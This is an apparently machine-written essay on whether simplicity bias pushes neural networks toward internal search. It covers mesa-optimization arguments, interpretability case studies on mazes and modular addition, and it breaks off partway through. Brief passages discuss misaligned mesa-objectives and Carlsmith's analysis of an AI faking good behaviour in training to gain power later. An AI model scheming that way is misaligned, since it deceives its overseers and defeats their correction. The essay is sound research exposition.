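# Does simplicity bias push trained networks toward internal search and planning?

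## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simpler solutions among those that fit the data. It is the basis of an argument in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The argument is that a system that has to act well in a varied world could have a separate rule for every situation, but a single procedure that searches for good actions would be shorter. If training favours short solutions, trained networks will therefore contain search, whether or not anyone designed it in. Researchers have since examined what a number of small networks, and parts of some large ones, have learned, and their findings can be used to test the argument.

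### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from random values. The network processes an example, and a loss function measures how far the output lies from the right answer. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change lowers the loss fastest, and moves all of them a small step that way. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, and one step is

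$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\theta).$$

The last term, $\lambda\theta$, is weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the parameters. A parameter stays large only if being large lowers the loss.

Nothing in the formula mentions how the network should reach its answers. Developers choose the data, the loss and the architecture, and the method is whatever gradient descent arrives at. Many methods can fit the same training examples and then part ways on examples the network has never seen. Good performance on unseen examples is generalization. (It sometimes arrives long after the network has fitted its training examples, a delayed jump known as grokking.)

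A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It goes through a fixed number of layers, each of which outputs numbers called activations. A network with thirty layers therefore performs thirty steps in sequence, however hard the input. Recurrent networks don't have this limit, because they apply one block of layers repeatedly and can run for longer on harder problems. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) compared the two designs by training networks on small mazes and testing them on large ones. Recurrent networks did better at equal depth, and some models trained with 20 iterations solved more than 70% of the large mazes when they ran for five extra iterations.

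### One maze, four ways to solve it

Each maze in this example has nine cells, numbered like a telephone keypad. The network receives a map of the open passages and must return the shortest route from cell 1 to cell 9. Maze A was in its training data. Maze B is the same except that the passage between 3 and 6 has closed and one between 5 and 6 has opened. Maze C is Maze B with an extra passage between 5 and 8, which creates a loop.

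```
  Maze A          Maze B          Maze C

1 - 2 - 3       1 - 2 - 3       1 - 2 - 3
|       |       |               |
4 - 5   6       4 - 5 - 6       4 - 5 - 6
|       |       |       |       |   |   |
7 - 8   9       7 - 8   9       7 - 8   9
```

Memorization means storing the answer to each training example, with no rule that covers new ones. A network that has memorized Maze A stores the route 1-2-3-6-9. It has not stored Maze B. If it uses the answer for the most similar maze it has stored, it returns A's route, which is blocked by the new wall between 3 and 6. Memorization can work on a nine-cell grid, because only 192 loop-free mazes connect all the cells. A 5×5 grid has 557,568,000 such mazes, and a training set of 50,000 covers about one in 11,000 of them.

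A heuristic is a rule that gives a good answer on some inputs without comparing candidate answers, and a bag of heuristics adds up the outputs of many such rules. Suppose a network has two rules. One casts two votes for a step right whenever the exit lies to the right and the way is open. The other casts one vote for a step down whenever the exit lies below and the way is open. On Maze A, these rules correctly lead the network along the top row and down the right-hand side. They also work on any unseen maze where those passages are open, so the network partly generalizes. On Maze B, it goes to 3 and gets stuck. Another rule could fix that failure, but the new set of rules would then fail on some other maze.

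Dead-end filling is a general rule that involves no search. It blocks every cell, apart from the start and the exit, that has only one open neighbour, and repeats until none is left. In Maze A this blocks 5 and 8, then 7, then 4, and leaves 1-2-3-6-9. In Maze B it blocks 3 and 8, then 2 and 7, and leaves 1-4-5-6-9. The rule solves every loop-free maze of any size without proposing a route. It does not fully solve Maze C, because cells 4, 5, 8 and 7 form a ring with no dead end, so the whole ring stays in the answer.

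Search means generating several candidates, evaluating them against a criterion and returning one that scores well. In Maze B, a search extends routes outward from 1, abandons 1-2-3 and 1-4-7-8, and finds that 1-4-5-6-9 reaches the exit. In Maze C, it also finds 1-4-7-8-5-6-9. The criterion is shortness, so it returns the first route, which takes four steps, rather than the second, which takes six. Planning means choosing the present action by forming and evaluating sequences of future actions, as in these mazes.

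### "General" and "searching" are different properties

Much of the dispute comes from treating generality and search as the same thing. Dead-end filling works on any loop-free maze without searching. A network can also search without being general. Suppose it stores the routes it met in training, checks each one against the walls of a new maze, and returns one that is open. This is search by the definition above. But if every training maze had a four-step route, the network has stored at most six routes, and it fails on any maze whose only route takes six steps. Performance on unfamiliar mazes is therefore weak evidence of whether a network searches.

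*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examined DT-Net, a recurrent network that an earlier team had trained on loop-free mazes of 9×9 squares (5×5 cells plus the walls between them). Given 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99. That result alone doesn't establish that the network searches, though it could easily give that impression.

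Knutson and colleagues then gave DT-Net mazes with loops, and it left the loops in its answers, as dead-end filling does on Maze C. A working shortest-path search would not make this mistake. Across 143,000 mazes, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including wrong answers. But its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start cell could have more than one open neighbour, as cell 1 does in Maze A, although dead-end filling handles such mazes. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that DT-Net learned the rule only approximately. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze network whose internal state appears to settle from the dead ends inward.

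### Search, control and writing things down

The definition of search used here derives from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that fits this description is a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, however it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The safety worry is that the objective inside the network may differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, an agent trained in mazes where all the doors are red may later navigate competently to red objects that are not doors.

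This definition leaves out a large class of effective systems. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating to correct any error, without ever comparing options. The essay *Selection vs Control* uses "control" for this kind of steering, where a system gets one path through the world and corrects it along the way, and "selection" for choosing among explicit options. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by formula. A chess program does both, since it has only one game to play but chooses each move by search. The essay argues that control without search can also be powerful, and perhaps dangerous, so finding no search in a system would not show that it is safe.

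It can be hard to tell reacting from searching. A walker in Maze B who keeps the left hand on the wall goes to 3, turns back and reaches the exit after eight steps. Each step is a reaction to the nearest wall, yet the walker is in a sense trying out corridors. The essay *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* sorts such cases by whether the options are tried out in the world or on a representation of it. The argument about simplicity concerns search on a representation inside the network.

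That also sets it apart from search that a language model writes out as text. A reasoning model produces intermediate text before it answers, and each piece feeds into the next forward pass, so the model can take far more steps in sequence than it has layers. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, measured how much this helps on 100 maze images. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 15, eight of which were near-empty grids with a straight-line route. It solved 92 with a low reasoning setting and 96 with a medium one. Where the reasoning is visible, as in Anthropic's Claude models, the model is plainly searching. It tries a path, hits a wall, backs up, tries another and compares lengths. Written search also has limits. On ten 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved four and ran out of its text allowance on two.

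Current AI systems do search in their written reasoning. Whether training also builds search into the forward pass is a separate question, and GPT-5.5's low scores without reasoning suggest that its forward pass does not perform a good maze search.

### What probes and patching can show

Behaviour alone cannot settle a claim about internal structure, so the case studies rely on tools for examining a network's activations. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the activations. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned to solve mazes. They could reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single position in the input.

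A good probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses at length. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. In the form described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter saves activations from a run on one input, writes some of them into a run on another input and watches the output. With the keypad mazes, the experimenter would run the network on Maze A, save the activation thought to record whether 3 and 6 connect, and insert it during a run on Maze B. If the answer moves towards A's route, the network was using that activation.

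Probing and patching can give opposite results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. In its final layers, probes read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly but patching flipped the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise found that many of the features a probe uses carry readable information but do not drive behaviour.

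Earlier attempts to steer maze-solving transformers along directions found by probes had also failed. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely reason. One of the two networks it studied recorded each passage with a pair of features, one specific to the passage and one generic, and a single probe direction would disturb both. When the researchers used a method that separates such features to switch on a passage that did not exist, the network often routed its path as if it did. This worked in 35% of cases in the network with paired features.

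Patching one location at a time can also miss interactions between locations, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. In 185 runs with three language models, the interaction they predicted was usually over ten times more visible when they patched two locations together. An edit that works may still affect only part of the mechanism. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), editing eleven internal channels redirected a cheese-seeking network, but less strongly than moving the cheese did.

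Even a clean patching result doesn't establish that a network searches. Dead-end filling and search both depend on whether 3 and 6 connect, so altering that fact changes the answer in either case. Search is harder to establish because the evidence must also cover rejected routes. In Maze B, there must be activations that represent the rejected route 1-2-3 and its failure, and altering them must change the answer.

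### Two questions in one

The argument from simplicity is that training favours simple solutions and that search is the simple solution. Either claim can be false even if the other is true, and the first depends on how "simple" is measured.

On loop-free mazes, dead-end filling and shortest-path search both fit every example. Dead-end filling repeats one local rule, while search has to keep track of several partial routes and compare them. The filling rule is probably shorter when written as a program, so a strong simplicity bias would lead away from search here. Knutson and colleagues wonder whether networks like DT-Net learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

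Knutson and colleagues also retrained DT-Net on more varied mazes, in which each wall had a small chance of opening and creating a loop. This ought to help the case for search, since dead-end filling doesn't work on mazes with loops. A 1% chance was enough to raise overall accuracy markedly. But as they added loops, the network got worse at generalizing to larger mazes, and they could no longer match its behaviour to any algorithm they knew.

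## The argument that compression favours search, and the objection from compute

The argument from simplicity goes back to Hubinger and colleagues. Its premises are that some tasks need complex policies, that training favours compressed policies, and that a search procedure is a compressed policy. The main objection, from 2022, is that a network has a fixed amount of computation for each input, and a method that takes few bits to write down may take too many steps to run.

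### The argument of 2019

A policy maps what a system observes to what it does. Tic-tac-toe needs only a simple policy, because a few rules are enough to play it perfectly, and a network trained on it would gain nothing from search. Chess has too many positions to list the right move for each, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. The argument that compression favours search is about tasks like chess, where the details vary enormously but the overall structure stays the same. Labelling random noise is also complex, but it has no structure to exploit, so compression is unlikely to help.

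The second premise is that training favours policies of low complexity. Penalties such as weight decay push towards them explicitly. Even without one, networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, and a network of limited size has to compress its policy to perform well.

The third premise is about search. A network that plays chess by search stores a procedure for working out what to do in each position, so it doesn't have to store a move for each one. It can also identify the important features of a position while it runs, so it needs less built-in knowledge.

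In the paper's starkest example, the training data contains a single maze. Writing down a 5,000-turn route at 2 bits per turn takes 10,000 bits, while a general path-finding program might take 2,000. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training on one maze could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes. On a nine-cell maze the same pressure would favour memorization, since a four-step route takes only 8 bits.

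These premises imply that training favours some compressed policy, which is a weaker conclusion than people often draw from them. Search is only one candidate, as dead-end filling shows. Hubinger and colleagues say only that training "might" find a mesa-optimizer this way.

They have a second argument, which is about variety and does not depend on description length. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits in total and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search while it runs uses up $f(x)$ of the training bits, and the rest go into tuning the policy directly. Each situation then receives

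$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because training has to spread its tuning over every situation. The second does not shrink, because a search works entirely on the situation at hand.

Take $P = 10{,}000$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$. With two situations, the best $x$ is 1, and tuning supplies nearly all of the 5,000 bits that each situation receives. With 1,000 situations, it is best to spend everything on search, which gives each situation 100 bits instead of the 10 that tuning alone would supply.

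Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One of them, that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, nearly guarantees the result, because it means that no heuristic, the main rival to search, can work in more than one situation. The result also depends on how much searching the network can do. If search can supply only 5 bits per situation, then with 1,000 situations tuning still supplies more, at about 10 bits each.

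The paper anticipates much of the later objection. A penalty on running time should work against mesa-optimizers, because it favours working out heuristics during training over searching at run time. Networks that can store and reuse intermediate results, such as recurrent networks, are more likely to contain search. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may never find a search algorithm if most of the algorithm has to be in place before any of it improves performance.

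### A stronger claim and a possible route

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, quotes a firmer conclusion from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, that we can "probably rule out" a trained AI made of many computations, each triggered by its own kind of situation. Wentworth's reason is that such a collection encodes a policy much less compactly than a search process with a simple objective does.

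johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, explains why training should care about compactness. If a policy needs only a few of a network's parameters, the others can take any value without disturbing it. Many settings of the whole network then produce that policy, and training is more likely to come across one of them. Suppose that each bit a policy needs halves the share of settings that produce it. A 2,000-bit policy then occupies $2^{6000}$ times as much of the space as an 8,000-bit one.

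Vendrov doubted this because he thought it implied that large networks contain a lot of slack. If so, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, by a factor of 10 to 100. In Vendrov's account, they managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is already a great deal of freedom when a model has billions of parameters. He added that the free directions may run across many parameters at once, in which case developers couldn't remove them simply by deleting individual parameters. The shrinking test therefore neither refutes nor supports the volume argument.

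Neither version explains how gradient descent would get from a memorized policy to a search procedure. Grokking suggests a route. Suppose a network has memorized what to do everywhere, and a crude search procedure forms somewhere inside it. At first the procedure gives the right answer only in a few easy regions. Handing over one region, $S$, makes the network simpler whenever

$$C_{\text{memorized}}(S) > C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{where}}(S),$$

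where each $C$ is a cost in bits and the last term is the cost of specifying when to use the search. If memorizing a puzzle level costs 100 bits, the search program 2,000 and the description of the region 200, the handover pays from the 23rd level onwards. Later regions are cheaper because the network already has the program. The search procedure would take over piece by piece.

This story is coherent, but the grokking experiments lend it little support. Their set-ups differ materially from how developers train language models, so they don't provide a mechanism by which search would emerge in those models. They do suggest, more generally, that simple solutions often exist but work only once many parts of a network are coordinated. The inequality also assumes that the simple alternative to memorization is search. In modular addition, the best-studied case of grokking, the network replaced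 its memorized answers with a trigonometric calculation rather than search.

### Counting bits and steps

This example uses an invented puzzle game in which each level takes 50 moves to solve. Each move goes in one of four directions, so recording it takes 2 bits. The network chooses one move per forward pass. The figures for heuristics and search are guesses, and only their rough proportions matter.

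| Method | Bits for 1,000 levels | Steps in sequence before a move |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized solutions | 1,000 × 50 × 2 = 100,000 | 1 |
| 200 heuristics of 40 bits | 200 × 40 = 8,000 | 2 |
| Search program | about 2,000 | 50 |

Search has the shortest description, and its advantage over memorization grows with the number of levels. Memorizing 10,000 levels would take a million bits, while the search program would still take 2,000. With only 20 levels, both would take 2,000 bits.

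Heuristics are harder to assess. They usually leave some levels unsolved, and a fair count includes the bits needed to handle those levels. If the 200 rules solve 900 levels and the network memorizes the other 100, the total is 8,000 + 10,000 = 18,000 bits. But if 50 good rules could solve every level, they would take no more bits than the search program. The comparison depends on how many regularities the game has, which has to be checked for each game.

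The order changes when we count steps. The 200 heuristics can run in parallel in one layer, and the next layer can add up their votes. A search that extends its candidate solutions one move at a time needs 50 sequential steps to find a 50-move solution, so a 10-layer network that performs one step per layer can only search ten moves deep.

Adding 40 layers would not fully solve the problem, because each layer in an ordinary network has its own parameters. The network would need a copy of the search step in every layer, and 50 copies of a 2,000-bit program take 100,000 bits, as many as memorizing all the levels. The true figure would be lower, since only the repeated part of the program needs copying. A programmer could describe the network briefly as one layer repeated 50 times, but gradient descent has to form each copy separately. A recurrent network avoids this duplication by storing the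 step once and running it 50 times.

Some problems need fewer layers than one per step. To find a route between two of 100 squares, a wide network could work out which pairs of squares lie within one step of each other, then combine those pairs to find which lie within two steps, then four, and so on. Six doublings cover 64 steps, so ten layers might be enough. But the network has to be wide enough to keep track of 10,000 pairs at once, and in a puzzle with movable pieces the number of possible arrangements quickly becomes too large for this.

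### Training under a fixed budget

The table's last column is essentially Vendrov's objection. The usual formal measure of a program's complexity is its length in some reference language, which ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3,628,800 shuffles on average to sort ten cards.

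Human programmers tend to look for short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Vendrov suggests that this habit makes explicit search seem like the natural solution. Deep learning instead has a fixed arrangement of parallel computation, with perhaps 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and little working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within those limits. Any computation used for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly, and Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours short descriptions far too weakly, if at all, to make up for that.

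A network with a billion parameters has the same number whether it uses 2,000 bits of search or 8,000 bits of heuristics. Saving parameters therefore matters only if training rewards it, through a penalty or through the volume effect that johnswentworth describes. But a method that needs more layers than the network has will give wrong answers whatever the penalty.

Carlsmith tried to quantify this kind of trade-off in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. Such an AI could have a simpler goal than an honest one, but it would have to do extra reasoning for each answer. Carlsmith imagines a network with a trillion parameters that can take about 10,000 steps in sequence. Ten steps of extra reasoning would use 0.1% of the steps, while representing an honest AI's more complicated goal might take 0.0001% of the parameters. On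 these figures, the share of steps used by the extra reasoning is a thousand times the share of parameters saved by the simpler goal.

Carlsmith puts little weight on the calculation. Both effects could easily disappear in the noise of training, and the estimate might not hold for recurrent networks or for reasoning that runs in parallel with other work. Carlsmith also finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague" about which notion they use and how training is supposed to select for it. The puzzle game is a clearer case, because the search there needs five times as many steps as the network has.

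Vendrov grants that the objection applies to search but not to control, so training might well produce something like an elaborate thermostat, with a goal and a representation of outcomes. The objection is also weaker in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut to use in place of search. Search then needs little or no more computation than the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could favour it. However, random mazes can still have a shortcut. DT-Net learned on random mazes, and dead-end filling worked on all of them.

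### Can search be made cheap?

johnswentworth replied that the objection pictures search as generating complete plans and throwing most of them away. Efficient search does much less than that. A person planning a trip to the shops doesn't compare hundreds of possible trips. Someone with a full calendar finds a free hour first, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and leaves the exact route for later.

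Rules of this kind are heuristics. johnswentworth argues that a general method can produce them, so a network's need for different heuristics on every task doesn't count against its using a general method. One such method is problem relaxation, which drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to guide work on the full problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight path to the exit, and the length of that path is an estimate of the remaining distance.

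The keypad mazes show when this helps and when it doesn't. In Maze C, a route that reaches cell 5 through 7 and 8 has taken four steps and needs at least two more, so a search that has already found the four-step route 1-4-5-6-9 can drop the detour without finishing it. In Maze B, the estimate doesn't help steer the search away from 1-2-3, because the steps taken so far and the estimated steps remaining add up to four for every cell, including those on the dead ends.

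Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone short of time benefits from looking for free time first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics and reuse it for many goals, which removes much of the apparent conflict between generality and efficiency.

The other reply is that search problems contain smaller search problems. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can do both if it accepts any start and destination. A network could call one reusable search procedure repeatedly, which should be more compact than having a separate procedure for each subproblem.

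Vendrov replied in the comments that general methods for producing heuristics were "a strong argument" for expecting efficient forms of search, and now thought such search substantially more likely to emerge. But Vendrov thought the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, since a transformer would need a separate copy of the procedure for each level of recursion. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, because weight decay favours small parameters, and small parameters need not mean a short description.

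Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that both sides had overlooked how often agents face new situations for which they cannot have memorized answers. Performance alone therefore favours agents that can handle new situations, even without a preference for simplicity. johnswentworth agreed. But this is a better argument for generality than for search, since any method that works on new cases would meet this need.

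Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov means a comparison of candidates, and calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. For johnswentworth, general-purpose search is any process that accepts a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it, however it finds the plan. The two definitions differ more as search becomes more efficient. A perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option, and Vendrov would no longer call it search. johnswentworth shows that good heuristics make search feasible with limited compute, but they also make the process less search-like in Vendrov's sense, which is the sense that probing and patching can test.

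### What evolution can show

The standard example of a mesa-optimizer is the human brain. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success, which produced fixed responses in plants and, in humans, brains that plan, often for ends unrelated to reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an "evocative analogy" and, up to a point, as proof that an optimization process can produce another optimizer.

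They also point out that gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, whereas evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that the brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to list, so the genome has to contain a compressed version. He calls this constraint a genomic bottleneck.

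Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) report in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the human genome holds about $10^9$ bits, while specifying each connection in the cortex would take at least $10^{15}$. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* holds up to 200 million bits, which is enough to specify the roughly 90,000 possible connections among its 302 neurons.

Vendrov argues that the bottleneck limits what the analogy can prove. If evolution selected for short descriptions and gradient descent does not, then the fact that brains plan is poor evidence about neural networks. Today's networks mostly have parameters to spare, but future training methods might add a bottleneck, for example if many computers trained one model together over slow connections.

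Shuvaev and colleagues also tested what a bottleneck does to an artificial network. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, learned to generate the first one's connection strengths. The generated network recognized 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured the pattern of the wiring as well as the typical size of the connections.

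Heavy compression therefore need not produce search, since the result here is still a digit recognizer. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of a spider, which can build a web soon after birth. Such abilities also passed through a bottleneck, so if compression were enough to produce planning, we would expect fewer of them to be fixed routines. The analogy with evolution shows that selection can produce planners, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens or whether compression was the cause.

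### Search mixed with heuristics

A network can combine search with heuristics. In the puzzle game, a network with 10 layers could look a few moves ahead and use heuristics to judge the resulting positions. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, written in a training programme for alignment researchers, predicts something like this, but messy. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of slower analysis. The moves approximate the results of a search, but the grandmaster does little or no searching in that second.

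Its main reason is the limited depth of a forward pass. If a network with $n$ layers could perform only $n$ steps of a tree search, it would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. A clean search algorithm repeats one operation many times, and a network without recurrence has to store that operation once per layer. But the layers of a transformer all read from and add to a shared running record. Earlier layers could add possible actions to this record and later layers could evaluate them, which leaves room for some kind of short search.

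The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Even without the program's usual tree search, its network has a rating of 3,055, above the best human players. The network may have excellent heuristics or it may simulate moves internally, and the post acknowledges that we can't determine which from the rating.

The predictions in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* make this view easier to test. One is about the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The textbook solution fills in a table of the best value for each weight. The post predicts that a trained network will not rediscover that method and will instead use heuristics that share some features with it. It makes the same prediction for mazes and chess. It also predicts that a language model will use different circuits to choose moves in Go and in chess, although one tree-search algorithm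 could handle both.

A commenter objected that the outcome should depend on the size of the problem. If the network has more layers than the largest weight, the textbook method fits and training may well find it, while a network with fewer layers can still approximate the method. This correction is useful because it replaces a general claim about networks with one about the ratio of depth to difficulty, which an experimenter can vary.

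### Predictions for the seven cases

If compression favours search, a network trained on enough varied cases should learn a single procedure for comparing options and use it across the whole task. More varied training should make this outcome more likely. It would count against this view if networks generalized well to new cases using rules that don't compare options.

If networks learn to search only when they have enough compute and few shortcuts are available, a network's depth matters as much as the variety of its training data. Recurrent networks should search more than non-recurrent ones, and accuracy should fall once a problem needs more steps than the network can run. A reasoning model should gain less from searching within the forward pass, because it can write its search out as text.

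If heuristics dominate, researchers should find many partial rules, with different circuits for different kinds of input. The network should do well on familiar cases but fail on some unusual ones. Extra layers would add more and better rules, but only fragments of search.

Nobody in the debate made a prediction for all seven cases, so the table contains what each view implies.

| Case | Compression favours search | Search where compute allows and shortcuts are few | Heuristics dominate |
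|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (clock arithmetic) | One short general method | One general method, if it fits in the layers | A patchwork of rules for different sums |
| Regression in context (fitting a formula to examples in the input) | A general procedure that searches for the best fit | A direct formula, or as many rounds of improvement as there are layers | Shortcuts tied to the formulas seen in training |
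| Path-finding | Search that works on any layout | Search whose reach grows with depth | Local rules that fail on unusual layouts |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Comparison of plans | Comparison of plans in recurrent networks, and better play with more time | Reactions to familiar arrangements of boxes |
| Chess | One look-ahead procedure for all positions | Short look-ahead where familiar patterns give no answer | Pattern recognition, with different circuits for different positions |
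| Othello, arithmetic and orbits | One compact procedure for each task | Partial rules wherever they are accurate enough | Partial rules throughout |
| Rhyming verse | Several possible endings compared before the line begins | At most a brief comparison | An ending that comes from association, with no comparison |

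## Modular addition: from memorized answers to a general rule

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, then 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. Researchers have followed networks' change from memorized answers to a general rule more closely on this task than on any other, and they know what the rule is.

### The discovery of grokking

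Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in tables that give the result of one operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, for every pair of symbols. The network trains on some of the entries and must predict the rest. The symbols don't indicate what they represent. For example, the training data may include the fact that symbols 12 and 30 give symbol 42, but nothing marks 12 as smaller than 30.

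The networks were transformers with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In the best-known run, one network trained on half of the 9,312 equations for division modulo 97 and answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to answer those equations correctly. Researchers had seen small late gains before, but a late climb from chance to near-perfect accuracy was new.

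The delay before the networks generalized depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the training set held 25–30% of a table for combining permutations of five items, each 1% of data removed increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on training and unseen entries rose more or less together. The networks did not generalize on some tables, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, where they only memorized the training entries even when trained on 95% of the table.

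Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped more than any other training change they tried. It more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the alternatives. But they left it out of their famous division run to show how late generalization can begin. Any explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay has to account for why the network generalized in that run without it.

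### Adding by turning

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, and the numbers formed a ring. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, then analyzed how it calculated its answers.

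The network first turns each number into angles. It represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Five frequencies matter in the main network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 to the number increases the angle by 14/113 of a circle. The angle for 50 is therefore six full turns plus 22/113 of a turn, which is equivalent to 70.1°. The angle for 80 is equivalent to 328.1°.

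Next the network adds the angles. If $A$ is the angle of the first number at some frequency and $B$ the angle of the second, two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of their sum:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \cos A \sin B + \sin A \cos B$$

For 50 and 80, the first line gives $0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) = 0.786$, the cosine of 38.2°. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 70.1° + 328.1° = 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°. The network approximates the multiplications in its attention heads, which bring together information about the two numbers, and in a layer of 512 neurons.

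The last step turns the angle back into a number. The network gives every possible answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. The logit is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. At frequency 14, the number 17 is also at 38.2°, so the difference between the angles is zero. This table shows the scores of three possible answers to 50 + 80 if all five frequencies count equally, which is only roughly true in the network.

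| Frequency | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A single frequency would be unreliable. Frequency 14 barely separates 17 from 25, because eight steps at that frequency come to almost exactly one turn, but the other frequencies distinguish them. 18 scores far worse than 25 even though it is only one away from 17, so the network's scores don't follow ordinary numerical closeness.

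This explanation passed tests that a plausible but wrong one would probably have failed. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

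The method can also work with very few parameters. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, placed the numbers on a circle in advance and found that five neurons with 20 parameters could add perfectly modulo 67. A network with 3,216 parameters learned the same algorithm without being given the circles.

### What happens during the wait

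Accuracy on unseen pairs stays low for thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rises sharply, as if the network had found the rule by chance. Nanda and colleagues could test whether it had, because they knew which frequencies the finished network would use. At earlier stages of training, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did on its training pairs without them.

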